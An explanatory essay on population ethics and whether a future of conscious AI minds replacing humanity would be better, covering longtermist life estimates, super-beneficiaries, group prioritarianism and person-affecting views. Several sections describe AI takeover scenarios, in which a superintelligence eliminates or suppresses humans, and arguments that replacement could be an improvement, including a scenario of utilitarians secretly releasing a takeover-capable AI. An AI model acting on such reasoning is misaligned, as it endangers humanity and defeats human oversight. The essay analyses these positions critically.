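# Population ethics and the replacement of humans by AI minds

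## Do longtermists count a future of AI minds as humanity's future?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Its textbook problems concern humans: whether a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small, happy one, or whether it is good to bring a happy child into the world. Conscious artificial minds could replace humanity, and they would raise the same problems on a much larger scale because they could be easy to copy and could live where humans can't.

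In the human-only future, humanity continues and nobody ever builds a conscious machine. In the AI-only future, digital minds (conscious minds that run on computer hardware) continue civilisation after the last human has died. In the mixed future, both kinds of mind exist together, in any proportion. *Succession* is a future in which AI minds take humanity's place. It could happen through killing, a peaceful decline in the human population, or a handover of resources that leaves some humans alive but in control of little of the world.

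The comparison is only hard if the AI minds matter, so the assumption here is that they are conscious and have high welfare, meaning that their lives go well for them. Nobody knows whether this would be so. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with digital minds*, asked experts whether and when computers with subjective experience will exist, and whether their net welfare would be positive or negative. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create them.

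The question of which of these futures is better is separate from the question of what anyone may do to bring it about. A world in which one man dies and his organs save five patients may be better than a world in which he lives and the five die, but it doesn't follow that a surgeon may kill him. A theory of which outcomes are better than others is called an *axiology*, and it doesn't settle what one ought to do.

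According to total utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, and we ought to bring it about. The first claim alone is called totalism. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only to the extent that it is better or worse for someone, so it is unclear why a happy mind that would otherwise never have existed should count in an outcome's favour. On partialist views, people have reason to favour those with whom they have a special relation, in this case other humans.

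In the literature on the far future, an *existential catastrophe* is an event that ends Earth-originating intelligent life early or permanently destroys most of its potential for good. The definition does not mention humans. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, concludes from this that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a catastrophe.

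### How many future lives, and whose

Strong longtermism is the thesis that the effect on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. Its standard defence is Greaves and MacAskill's *The case for strong longtermism* (2021); the published version is a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). The argument requires that the expected number of future lives be vast, and that some present choices make a lasting difference to how those lives go or to whether anyone lives them. The expected number is the average of the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities.

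For the first, Greaves and MacAskill take six scenarios from Newberry's estimates. Newberry multiplied the lives a region could hold per century by the number of centuries civilisation might last there.

| Where civilisation lives | Lives per century, no digital life | Total future lives | Lives per century, digital life | Total future lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
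| Solar System | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

Including digital life multiplies the total for Earth by ten thousand and the total for the Milky Way by a billion. The totals are larger because digital minds would survive journeys between stars more easily than bodies would, could live in a wider range of environments, and could turn energy into conscious life more efficiently.

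The totals differ by so many orders of magnitude that the largest scenario one takes at all seriously dominates the expected number of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill point out that even a 0.01% credence in biological humans filling the Milky Way contributes 10³² lives. The same credence in digital minds filling it contributes 10⁴¹. So anyone who reasons this way and does not dismiss digital minds outright should conclude that, in expectation, almost everyone who will ever live is digital.

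The paper doesn't emphasize AI minds, and its case for strong longtermism works without them. Its main estimate is 10²⁴ future beings, far below what the table would support, and it also tests the argument on 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴, figures one can reach with zero credence in digital sentience. If AI minds are counted, though, they far outweigh everything else in the total.

*digital minds are most of what matters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls all other welfare "a rounding error" next to the welfare of expected digital minds. Longtermism developed within the effective altruism movement, but most effective altruists don't agree with this view. In the movement's regular survey, about 47% of respondents disagreed that most expected value in the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological entities, and 22.2% agreed. One of the people behind the survey posted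 these results in a comment on Matthew Barnett's *A reflection on the posts I have written*. Among respondents who rated AI risk a top priority, more agreed (36.6%) than disagreed (29.6%), and the most highly engaged members split almost evenly.

The 47% who disagreed were not necessarily choosing humans over machines. They might think conscious software is unlikely, expect people to build little of it, or think that adding up welfare across trillions of lives is the wrong way to measure value. The survey question does not separate these reasons. The figures do show that most of the people who know the table's arithmetic best are not persuaded by it.

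### A word that covers both

A footnote in Greaves and MacAskill's paper extends the word "human" beyond *Homo sapiens* to any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, "even if they are non-biological". On a literal reading, some AI-only futures are human futures, and the death of the last biological human is not necessarily human extinction.

The footnote leaves open which AI minds count as "descendants." An emulation of a scanned human brain clearly would. A superintelligence that overthrew the company that trained it would be a descendant only in the loosest sense, though the minds it went on to create might have as much moral status as ours.

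The same move started a quarrel four years later, during the Effective Altruism Forum's Existential Choices Debate Week in March 2025. *Discussion Thread* records the exchanges. Participants voted on whether it is better, at the margin, to reduce the chance of "our extinction" than to increase the value of futures in which "we survive". The organisers defined "our" and "we" as Earth-originating intelligent life, because most of the value in expected futures probably lies in worlds where digital minds matter morally and flourish.

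One voter protested that this changed the meaning completely. If an AI took over this century and all biological humans died, the stated definition would not count that as extinction as long as the AI survived. This voter ignored the definition and voted fairly strongly for preventing extinction. Another voter accepted it, reasoned that work on AI risk is almost entirely about the value of futures in which "we" survive "even if all the humans die", and voted the opposite way. Both had AI takeover in mind, but they voted differently because they used the word "extinction" differently.

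The organiser then proposed a revised definition that would count a world of morally valuable digital minds as survival, and a world in which an intelligent but unconscious AI replaced humanity as extinction. A participant objected that this builds a judgement about value into the question. People who think there are no moral facts to settle the matter could disagree forever about whether an extinction had occurred. It is also unclear how to classify an AI system that is mostly unconscious but has a little moral value in some component. The objection is a good one, because the voters were arguing partly about whether humanity's replacement by AI would be a loss, and the revised definition settles that before anyone votes. It is cleaner to define "extinction" as the end of the human species and then ask how valuable the successor world is.

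### Extinction and takeover

The second half of the longtermist argument concerns our influence over the far future. Most effects of present actions fade or become impossible to foresee. Greaves and MacAskill look for exceptions among "persistent states", conditions of the world that tend to last extremely long once they arise. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley 2021) compares the world to a golf ball that the wind pushes around a green until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is the obvious example of a persistent state. If 10¹⁴ lives lie ahead, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives in expectation.

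Greaves and MacAskill take their scenario of takeover by a superintelligent AI from Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell. In it, an AI improves itself until it far exceeds human ability. To achieve its aims, whatever they are, it then gathers resources and removes threats, which gives it a motive to eliminate humans or suppress them permanently. Since it could copy itself indefinitely and would not age, its rule could last as long as civilisation does.

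But that civilisation could be enormous. A ruling AI that wanted to build temples, do research or make paperclips (the stock example) could do more with more resources, so it would have reason to settle the stars, and a large workforce would help. Nearly all the workers might be AIs. Greaves and MacAskill accept that such AIs would plausibly have moral status, and conclude that how well or badly the workers' lives go matters morally. Unlike an asteroid that kills everyone, takeover leaves a future population, whose value depends largely on what the ruling AI wants. For the same reason, Greaves and MacAskill think AI risk should worry people who, on person-affecting grounds, see little wrong with extinction as such.

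The paper still assigns at least a 0.1% chance, over the coming century, to an AI-driven catastrophe at least as bad as extinction. It supposes that $1 billion of careful spending would avert 1% of that risk. On its main estimate of 10²⁴ future beings, every $100 spent would then do as much good as saving a trillion lives.

However, the 0.1% covers only outcomes at least as bad as an empty world, such as a future almost without welfare or one full of miserable workers. Greaves and colleagues likewise describe a catastrophic AI outcome as one that leaves humanity's future "near-worthless". For a totalist, the 0.1% would not include a takeover after which trillions of digital minds flourish. How likely such a takeover is compared with other kinds matters a great deal, but neither paper estimates it.

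MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book for general readers, discusses AI takeover in its chapter on value lock-in, the point after which the values that steer civilisation stop changing. The chapter also discusses cases in which human rulers use AI to make their own ideology permanent. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes long stretches of the book, including the claim that a ruling ideology "could in principle persist as long as civilization does". Some civilisation continues in all of these scenarios, and the danger is that it will be the wrong one.

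Hanson doubts that an AI civilisation's initial aims would be permanent. Firms, clubs and cities outlive their members, but their values still change. Software doesn't die of old age, but it does degrade. He expects that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. If Hanson is right, initial aims are less lasting than longtermists suppose, and an AI civilisation might drift away from bad aims as well as good ones.

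MacAskill extended this thought to human extinction in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not develop intelligence and rebuild civilisation before Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this region of space at about even. Preventing human extinction therefore mainly affects "who occupies our corner of the cosmos, rather than whether it gets occupied". If one expects the replacements to be as good as humans, the far-future value of preventing extinction falls by roughly 75%. Two successive even chances of a replacement would give that figure, since they leave a one-in-four chance that the region stays empty.

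If AI takes over, an AI civilisation will almost certainly replace the human one. So believing that civilisation is better than emptiness doesn't show that takeover is bad in the long run. To show that, one must also judge that the AI civilisation would be worse than the human one. MacAskill expects most readers to think it would be, and doesn't object, but he asks why they feel entitled to that judgment while they call it hopeless to say whether American or Chinese dominance this century would lead to a better far future. One could answer that any two human-run futures resemble each other far more than either resembles an AI-run one. MacAskill responds that human-run futures probably differ dramatically in value too.

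### Is the far future a reason to delay AI?

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI who favours giving AIs legal rights, uses the difference between extinction and takeover to argue against a common case for slowing AI down. That case rests on the "astronomical waste" argument, according to which the future is so large that even a tiny reduction in the chance of losing it outweighs almost any loss from reaching it later. On this view, because AI might kill everyone, almost any delay is justified if it makes AI a little safer.

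In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, Barnett objects to the second step because, if AI kills everyone, civilisation carries on without humans and the astronomically large future may still happen. Barnett calls the death of every human a devastating tragedy, but counts it as eight billion deaths, not the loss of 10²⁴ lives. Barnett adds that advanced AI might cure diseases and slow ageing, and estimates that delaying it by a decade could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people.

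A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If we count only deaths and assume that a ten-year delay leads to one billion of them, then delay is justified only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 12.5 percentage points, given that extinction by AI would kill eight billion people. If extinction by AI would instead mean the loss of 10²⁴ lives, a cut of one part in 10¹⁵ is enough. Barnett's estimate of one billion is high, since about 60 million people die each year from all causes. Using 600 million lowers the first threshold to 7.5 points, but many people who favour delay still could not honestly claim that it would reduce the risk by that much.

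The best reply comes from a commenter who grants Barnett nearly everything. Even if AI minds matter as much as humans, and an AI-run future is as important as a human one, it would still make a great difference which AIs inherit the world: whether they have social instincts, whether they can form peaceful coalitions, and whether they start out at war with one another or with time to think. A pause could be used to study these questions.

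This brings back the astronomical numbers. If delay improved a future of 10²⁴ lives by one part in a billion, the gain would equal 10¹⁵ lives, a million times Barnett's billion deaths. Barnett answers that people might not use the extra time well. They might entrench their own biases or the dominance of their species, and enforcing a pause would require large-scale surveillance and coercion. These are serious reasons to doubt that delay would help, but they don't reduce the stakes. Barnett's argument shows that the whole future need not be lost if humans die out, but a totalist can accept this and still favour a pause if they think it would produce even slightly better successors.

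Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dispute a different premise, that AI successors would flourish. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they predict that on the world's current course a superintelligence would produce a future that is horrifying even to someone who welcomes strange alien civilisations. Barnett's defence is that minds of such complexity would very probably have inner lives, which a functionalist (someone who thinks that consciousness depends on what a system does, not what it is made of) will find hard to deny. That argument supports the claim that they would be conscious, but it gives little reason to think that they would be happy or that a ruling AI would create many of them.

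Suppose the AI minds would be happy and numerous, and that the AI-only future really is better. Greaves and MacAskill's argument from what is better to what we ought to do still would not justify killing anyone. Their premise is that one ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraint forbids it, and the personal prerogatives at issue are comparatively minor. A side-constraint is a moral limit on what one may do even for a good end, most obviously the ban on killing. They think the long-term benefits of the French Revolution could not have justified the guillotine, because such serious constraints are close to absolute and there is almost always another way to achieve much the same good. A peaceful handover to AI minds would not appear to break such a constraint, but it would also have to meet the condition about personal prerogatives, and giving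 up the human future is hardly a minor sacrifice.

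## Does total utilitarianism favour replacing humans with happier AI minds?

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the basic worry in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more welfare from any resource than others lose by giving it up. Under total utilitarianism, we should produce the greatest sum of welfare, so it seems we should give every meal, house and hospital bed to the monster until all of us have been "sacrificed in the monster's maw". Nozick thought this counted against the theory.

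Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as that of the happiest human. But the same result follows from a large enough population, and one millions of times larger than ours is easy to imagine. If enough other beings could live happily on what we consume, their total welfare would outweigh ours even if none of them was unusually happy.

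Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could fit both descriptions. They think "monster" is an offensive name for someone who merely has an extraordinarily good life, so they call any being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving welfare from resources a *super-beneficiary*. They list nine ways in which digital minds might qualify, and four of them matter most here:

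- **Copying.** A human baby takes nine months to make and decades to raise. Software copies itself as fast as someone can supply the hardware, and each copy is an adult.
- **Living costs.** A digital mind needs no food, housing or medicine. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would buy 120 times as much life.
- **Speed.** Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.
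- **Pleasure.** Boredom and satiety cut human pleasures short, and a designer could leave them out. Evolution may also have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can cost an animal all its future offspring while no single meal gains it nearly as much. Engineered minds could have pleasures as intense as those pains.

David Mathers objects in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* that the item on copying doesn't belong on the list. A large population can have a lot of total welfare without any member of it, or the population as a whole, being good at turning resources into welfare. Suppose twenty billion digital minds each needed as much energy as a person to be as happy as a person. They would have more total welfare than eight billion humans, but taking energy from the humans to run more digital minds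 wouldn't increase total welfare.

The objection is right about the definition. Copying still matters, because it removes the limit on how much welfare extra resources can produce. A rich person's tenth house adds little to that person's happiness, whereas the same money could always run another digital mind. If doubling a mind's speed takes roughly twice the hardware, as Shulman and Bostrom expect it to at first, the hardware for a thousand ordinary minds could instead run one mind a thousand times as fast. The same resources could then support either a large population, as in Parfit's case, or a single mind like Nozick's monster.

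Mathers also points out that the paper cites no evidence that digital minds would take fewer resources to sustain than people, and doubts that minds differ in the greatest pleasure they can feel. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might also get stuck repeating it. That could still be a wonderful life if welfare is just pleasure, but it would be a poor one if a good life needs a balance of friendship, knowledge and achievement.

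### Ten AI minds for one human

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, shows that the problem extends well beyond utilitarianism. Suppose the resources that sustain one happy human could sustain ten AI minds, each with 100 times the human's welfare. Under the principle Hong calls Beneficent Replacement, replacing the human with the ten AI minds always makes the world better. Now suppose a universe has the resources to support 100 humans, and they are replaced in this way one at a time. Because "better than" is transitive (if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A), the final all-AI world is better than every earlier world, including the one with a single human left.

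An example shows why each swap is acceptable on so many theories. Suppose each human has a welfare of 1 and each AI mind has 100. On totalism, each swap is an improvement because it removes 1 unit of welfare and adds 1,000. Averagism ranks worlds by welfare per head. The first swap leaves 109 individuals with a total of 1,099 units, so the average rises from 1 to about 10, and it keeps rising with further swaps until it reaches 100.

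Prioritarianism gives extra weight to the welfare of the worse off, but it still favours replacing one human with ten happier AI minds. One version adds up the square roots of everyone's welfare. Ten AI minds with a welfare of 100 each then contribute 10 apiece, or 100 in total, while the human, with a welfare of 1, contributed 1. Even if we don't count any welfare above the best human level, ten lives at that level are worth more than one. Prioritarianism favours a badly off person over a better-off one when both exist, but here each of the ten new lives adds value of its own. Of the standard views that Hong surveys, only strong person-affecting ones reject the swap, because nobody is better off after it.

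The comparison so far leaves open how the human disappears. Totalism only ranks the worlds, but total utilitarianism also requires us to bring about the best one and has no separate rule against killing. A violent replacement would cause terror and grief, so a utilitarian would prefer that people had fewer children. But each swap gains 999 units, so those harms would not be a reason to keep humans around.

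Someone can accept that a population of happier AI minds would be better than a human one and still deny that we are obliged to replace humans with them. *Absolutist AI* (2023) recommends building AI systems that take this position. A system that maximises welfare might see replacing 100 humans with a million happier super-beneficiaries as a great improvement. Its developers could train it to believe that humans are worth more, but it might then decide that human DNA is the reason and replace us with unconscious creatures that have it. The paper instead proposes a system with an absolute duty not to replace humans, which can still believe that, for any human population, some population of super-beneficiaries would be more valuable.

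### Giving priority to groups

Hong thinks defenders of humanity shouldn't have to rely on such duties, and looks for a theory that values only welfare and still rejects total replacement. His proposal, Group Prioritarianism, gives priority to worse-off groups:

O = g(wₛ) + g(wₕ)

Here O is the value of the outcome, wₛ is the total welfare of the AI minds and wₕ is the total welfare of humans. The function g is concave, so each extra unit of welfare in a group adds less value than the one before. Once the AI minds have an enormous amount of welfare, ten more of them may add less value than one human.

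Let humans receive x% of all resources and the AI minds y%, where x + y = 100. If AI minds are 1,000 times as efficient, we can write human welfare as x and AI welfare as 1,000y. When g is the square root, we maximise √x + √(1,000y). At the best split, moving a small amount of resources to either side gains nothing, so 1/(2√x) = √1,000/(2√y). This gives y = 1,000x, so humans get 1/1,001 of the resources, or about 0.1%.

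When g is the logarithm, the task is to maximise ln x + ln(1,000y), which equals ln x + ln y + ln 1,000. The AI minds' superior efficiency is now a constant that no split can change, so each group gets half. The same method gives the answer for other curves:

| Function g | Best share for humans |
|---|---|
| Square root of w | 0.1% |
| Fourth root of w | 9% |
| Logarithm of w | 50% |
| −1/w | 97% |

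The result therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of curve, and Hong gives no independent reason for any of them. Even a concave curve would leave humans with nothing if it were gentle enough.

The theory also depends on what counts as a group. It becomes ordinary prioritarianism if every individual is a separate group and totalism if all minds form one group, and both of these views favour replacement. Hong suggests that the groups that matter are those that help explain very large differences in welfare, as the division between humans and super-beneficiaries does. He also says we can't identify the right groups without consulting our judgements about which distributions are better. That is a reasonable way to build a theory, but the theory then gives little independent support to the judgement that humans should survive, since we used that judgement to choose the groups.

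There may also be many groups of AI minds. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. If there were 99 relevant kinds of AI mind, humans' share under the logarithm would be 1% rather than half.

Splitting groups also causes problems among humans. If g is the square root, a population with 1,000 units of welfare has a value of about 32 as one group. If the majority oppresses bald people just enough to make them a separate group, and each group has about 500 units, the value rises to almost 45. To avoid saying that the oppression improved the world, Hong holds that populations containing different groups can't be ranked. This implies that the oppression didn't make the world worse either, which he admits is unsavoury. The rule also threatens his main conclusion, because an all-AI world seems to lack a group that the mixed world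 contains, so the two should be impossible to rank. Hong can call the all-AI world worse only if an extinct humanity still counts as a group, with a welfare of zero.

In Hong's hardest case, "Neglect the masses", the Few are a handful of extremely happy royals, and the Masses are an astronomical number of people whose lives are barely worth living. We can either double the welfare of everyone in the Masses or create one more royal with a merely okay life. If g is concave enough and the Masses are numerous enough, Group Prioritarianism recommends creating the royal.

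Neither of Hong's two functions gives this result, however. With the logarithm, doubling a group's welfare always adds the same amount of value, however large the group, and one okay life can't match that unless it doubles the welfare of the Few. With the square root, doubling adds more value the larger the group is. The case needs a curve that levels off, such as −1/w, which is the curve in the table that gives humans more than half of everything. The result is therefore a problem mainly for people who want humanity to keep most of the universe. Hong is prepared to accept it anyway, because humans are the Few compared with insects, and a theory that always favoured the Masses might give our resources to insects.

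### A small share for humans

A total utilitarian need not adopt a new theory to leave room for humans, if the room costs very little. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- **A:** humans get all resources.
- **B:** super-beneficiaries get all resources.
- **C:** super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

By totalist standards C is about 99.99% as good as B. They suggest that by ordinary human standards C may also be more than 90% as good as A, because a civilisation of digital minds would be so rich. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, so 0.01% of it would be at least ten million.

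Mathers notes that they never explain the 90%. Presumably they think a person with everything money can buy gains little from more money. But Bostrom himself suggested in an earlier paper that future technology might give humans new and expensive ways to be happy. If so, the other 99.99% could matter a great deal to us.

A strict total utilitarian would rather give all resources to happier AI minds than reserve 0.01% for humans, even if the second outcome is 99.99% as good. In a galaxy that could hold 10⁴⁵ digital lives, the human share would displace about 10⁴¹ of them. Reserving that share makes more sense for someone who isn't certain that total utilitarianism is true.

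How strongly moral uncertainty supports C depends on how one handles that uncertainty. One method multiplies the stakes under each theory by the probability that the theory is correct. Someone who gives totalism a 1% chance would then count the 10⁴¹ lives as 10³⁹, still vastly more than the eight billion people alive today, and would choose B while thinking totalism almost certainly false. Another method limits each theory's influence to its probability, however many lives are at stake, so someone using it would set something aside for humans. Shulman and Bostrom find the second result more plausible, though they don't defend a method that produces it. They also support C for a political reason, which is that people who disagree about A and B could agree on C in advance and avoid a fight.

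The agreement might not last. Once the AI minds exist, they are actual rather than possible beneficiaries, and every resource that humans keep could do more good for them. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income. If humans and a fast-growing digital population all received equal payments, each payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. If the money went to those who benefit most from it, it would go to the AI minds, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year. If each mind had one vote, the AI minds would be the majority and would control taxes and property.

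Mathers replies that states already pay disabled people more because they need more, and nobody calls this unfair to everyone else. Need could justify paying humans enough to live on, but it is hard to see how it could justify giving them ten million stars.

Shulman and Bostrom's solution is to create mostly happy AI minds that want to keep the agreement. They test restrictions on such minds by asking whether we would accept the same restrictions on humans in the same position. If people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, governments would probably limit births. If people could copy themselves before an election, the copies might have to share one vote.

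Designing minds to consent is harder to defend, since we would object to parents who engineered obedient children. Shulman and Bostrom answer that an AI has no natural default preferences, so its programmer has to choose some, and that a well-designed AI need not have suppressed desires that conflict with those preferences. But having to choose some preferences doesn't entitle the programmer to choose the ones that protect the programmer's property.

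### Would the AI minds be numerous and happy?

The 67 experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed in early 2025 also estimated how soon conscious digital minds would exist. Their median estimates were a 20% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Assuming that the first one is a machine-learning system created by 2040, their median forecast was that digital minds would match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years and a trillion within ten.

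Welfare capacity is the capacity to be benefited or harmed, so digital minds with the welfare capacity of a trillion humans could suffer as much as a trillion humans. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as neutral, the median forecast of digital minds' net welfare after ten years was 5 and the mean was 4.4. A fifth of those who answered expected it to be negative. Some hoped that developers would design minds to enjoy their work, and others feared neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training. If the pessimists are right, total utilitarianism implies that it would be wrong to create these minds at all, and that creating more of them would be worse.

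The experts doubted that there would soon be many utility monsters. Asked what share of digital welfare would come from minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity, they gave a median answer of 7.5%, and the most common answer was zero. They expected something closer to Parfit's large population. But Caviola and Saad didn't ask how much welfare digital minds would produce per unit of resources, which Hong's argument depends on. They also warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took digital minds seriously.

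*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) forecasts that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. Shiller counts systems by observable traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, whether or not they are conscious. A total utilitarian must count only the conscious ones, because replacing people with billions of systems that feel nothing would destroy nearly everything of value on that view.

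### Utilitarians at AI companies

AI Frontiers' essay *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026) argues that this is already a practical danger because people with utilitarian views have so much influence at AI companies. Its most direct evidence is an estimate by UC Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. He estimates that another 5% are comfortable with it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. The essay also describes personal ties between Anthropic's staff and the founders of effective altruism, and quotes two writers linked to Forethought: Matthew Adelstein, who wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs", and Tom Davidson, who has written that human takeover might be worse than AI takeover.

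This evidence is weak. Critch's figures are one person's estimate, and people's friendships and marriages don't show what they think about extinction. The essay acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by a single human, and that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. Most effective altruists, according to their own survey, don't accept even the weaker claim that digital minds account for most of the future's expected value.

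AI Frontiers makes a stronger case about the theory itself. The essay compares the 0.01% share to a terrarium and argues that, despite this offer, utilitarians who had to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs. That is correct for a strict total utilitarian who accepts Hong's numbers. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* finds a similar gap between argument and conclusion in three books on moral concern for animals and AI. Their arguments point towards giving humanity much lower priority, but the authors all settle for something more modest. The reviewer suspects that the radical conclusion may be right. The critics of utilitarianism in the AI Frontiers essay would call that conclusion a reason to reject the arguments. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that humanists should take the lead instead because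 the effective altruism movement is too open to handing the future to AI.

A utilitarian's best answer is that the choice can wait. If civilisation could last a billion years, finding out whether AI minds are conscious and happy could take a century and still use only about one ten-millionth of that time, while handing the world to unconscious machines could lose nearly all of the future's value. Total utilitarianism also doesn't favour AI as such. If humans could upload their minds or be redesigned to feel much greater happiness, some super-beneficiaries might be former humans.

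This answer works only while the choice stays open. The essay imagines that voters decide to keep humans in control of everything, and that utilitarians see the decision as a permanent loss of most of the future's welfare. They might then release an AI that shares their values and can take over. A utilitarian can reply that people who do this in secret are likely to be wrong about what the AI values, and that a mistake could ruin the future for both humans and AI minds. That is a strong reason not to do it, but it depends on the chance of error, so it would weaken as people became better at predicting what an AI will do.

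## Do person-affecting views protect humanity, or only people alive now?

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but "neutral about making happy people". If he was right, the happiness of the trillions of AI minds in the utilitarian case for succession gives us no reason to create them. But we would also have no such reason to create happy humans, so how far his view protects humanity depends largely on how humanity would end.

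### Three routes to succession

Take a world with two people in it, Maya and Tom. If humanity continues, each has a lifetime welfare of 80, and they have a child, Cleo, who also has 80. AI minds with a welfare of 100 each could take over in three ways:

| | Maya | Tom | Child | AI minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity continues | 80 | 80 | Cleo, 80 | none |
| Killing | 30 | 30 | none | 100 each |
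| No children | 80 | 80 | none | 100 each |
| Gradual handover | 80 | 80 | Dev, 40 | 100 each |

Killing Maya and Tom leaves each of them 50 worse off. If they instead have no children, they live as well as before, and Cleo isn't worse off because she never exists.

In the gradual handover, a government transfers land and energy to AI minds, leaving each new human generation smaller and poorer. The policy also changes where people work and when they conceive, so Maya and Tom have Dev instead of Cleo. Dev's life is half as good as Cleo's would have been, but it is worth living, and without the policy he would not have existed. Parfit's version of this non-identity problem concerned a society that exploits its environment and leaves a poorer world to people who owe their existence to that choice.

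So only killing clearly makes someone worse off. The childless route might too, since a last generation could be lonely and short of carers. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people do now has value for them only if others come after them. If being the last generation lowered Maya and Tom to 78 each, the 4 lost units would count on a person-affecting view, but Cleo's 80 still wouldn't.

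The resulting position, sometimes called the *equivalence view*, holds that extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad. On this view, extinction would not be bad if an AI used honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, but it would be the worst possible catastrophe if the AI released a plague that killed everyone, because nothing could kill more people. *Further-loss* views hold that extinction is also bad because something of value is missing afterwards.

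### Why a strong view can't rank the worlds

On a strong person-affecting view, one outcome can be better than another only if some person is better off in it, so the view rules out Hong's principle of Beneficent Replacement. But its defenders must also explain how the world before a swap compares with the world after it, and they cannot call the two equally good.

Suppose World 1 contains 100 humans. World 2 contains 99 of them and ten AI minds with a welfare of 100 each, and the missing human never existed. On a person-affecting view, neither world is better, because nobody is better off in one than in the other. But they aren't equally good either. Imagine World 2+, which is the same as World 2 except that one AI mind has a welfare of 10,000. World 2+ is better than World 2, since that mind gains and nobody loses. If World 2 were exactly as good as World 1, World 2+ would be better than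 World 1 too. Yet nobody is better off in World 2+ than in World 1, because that mind doesn't exist in World 1, and on this view existing can't be better for someone than never existing.

The way out is to call Worlds 1 and 2 incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The defender of humanity can then deny that replacement would be an improvement, but can't say it would be a loss.

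The most extreme strong views treat any two outcomes with different populations as incomparable. On those views, even the outcome in the killing row of the first table is no worse than the one in which humanity continues, because the AI minds exist in only one of them. Someone with such a view can still say that killing Maya and Tom is wrong, but the reason has to come from a theory of what people may do to one another rather than from the ranking of outcomes.

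### Person-affecting views that accept replacement

Weak person-affecting views avoid this incomparability by treating effects on particular people as one dimension of value among several. On these views, Cleo's future can be better than Dev's because it contains more welfare, even though nobody is better off in it. But the welfare of new AI minds can then also outweigh the loss of humans. Suppose a loss to someone already alive counts ten times as much as the same amount of welfare in a new life. Killing Maya and Tom then counts as a loss of 1,000, and Cleo's absence as a loss of another 80. Eleven AI minds contribute 1,100, which outweighs both losses combined.

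A larger example separates the person-affecting views that endorse killing and replacing people from those that don't. Suppose we must choose one of three futures:

| Future | 8 billion people alive now | Later humans | AI minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1,000 each | 1 trillion at 1,000 | none |
| AI servants | 2,000 each | 1 trillion at 2,000 | 10 trillion at 1 |
| Replacement | 10 each, killed early | none | 11 trillion at 10,000 |

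*Presentism* counts only people who are already alive, and narrow *necessitarianism* counts only people who will exist whatever we choose, so both favour the future with servants. Both reject the killing, but they also favour creating ten trillion minds whose lives are barely worth living.

A two-step rule based on the work of the economist Partha Dasgupta favours the humans-only future. The rule first eliminates any outcome that is worse than another with the same number of people. This rules out the servant future, because the replacement future has the same number of individuals and far more welfare. The rule then selects the remaining outcome that is best for the people who exist either way.

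Other person-affecting views support replacement. On one family of these views, we should minimise harm, where a person's harm is the gap between the welfare they get and the most they could have had. In the humans-only future, 1.008 trillion humans each fall 1,000 short of what they would have had in the servant future, a total of about 1,000 trillion. With replacement, eight billion people each fall 1,990 short, a total of about 16 trillion, and the later humans have no shortfall because they never exist. The servant future does worst, because ten trillion AI minds each fall 9,999 short.

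### Miserable minds and happy minds

Under Narveson's slogan, we are neutral about making happy people. If we were also neutral about making miserable ones, we would have no reason to spend even a dollar to stop someone from creating a billion AI minds in agony. *Asymmetric* views avoid this implication because they count the welfare of new people whose lives are bad, though they don't require us to create people whose lives are good.

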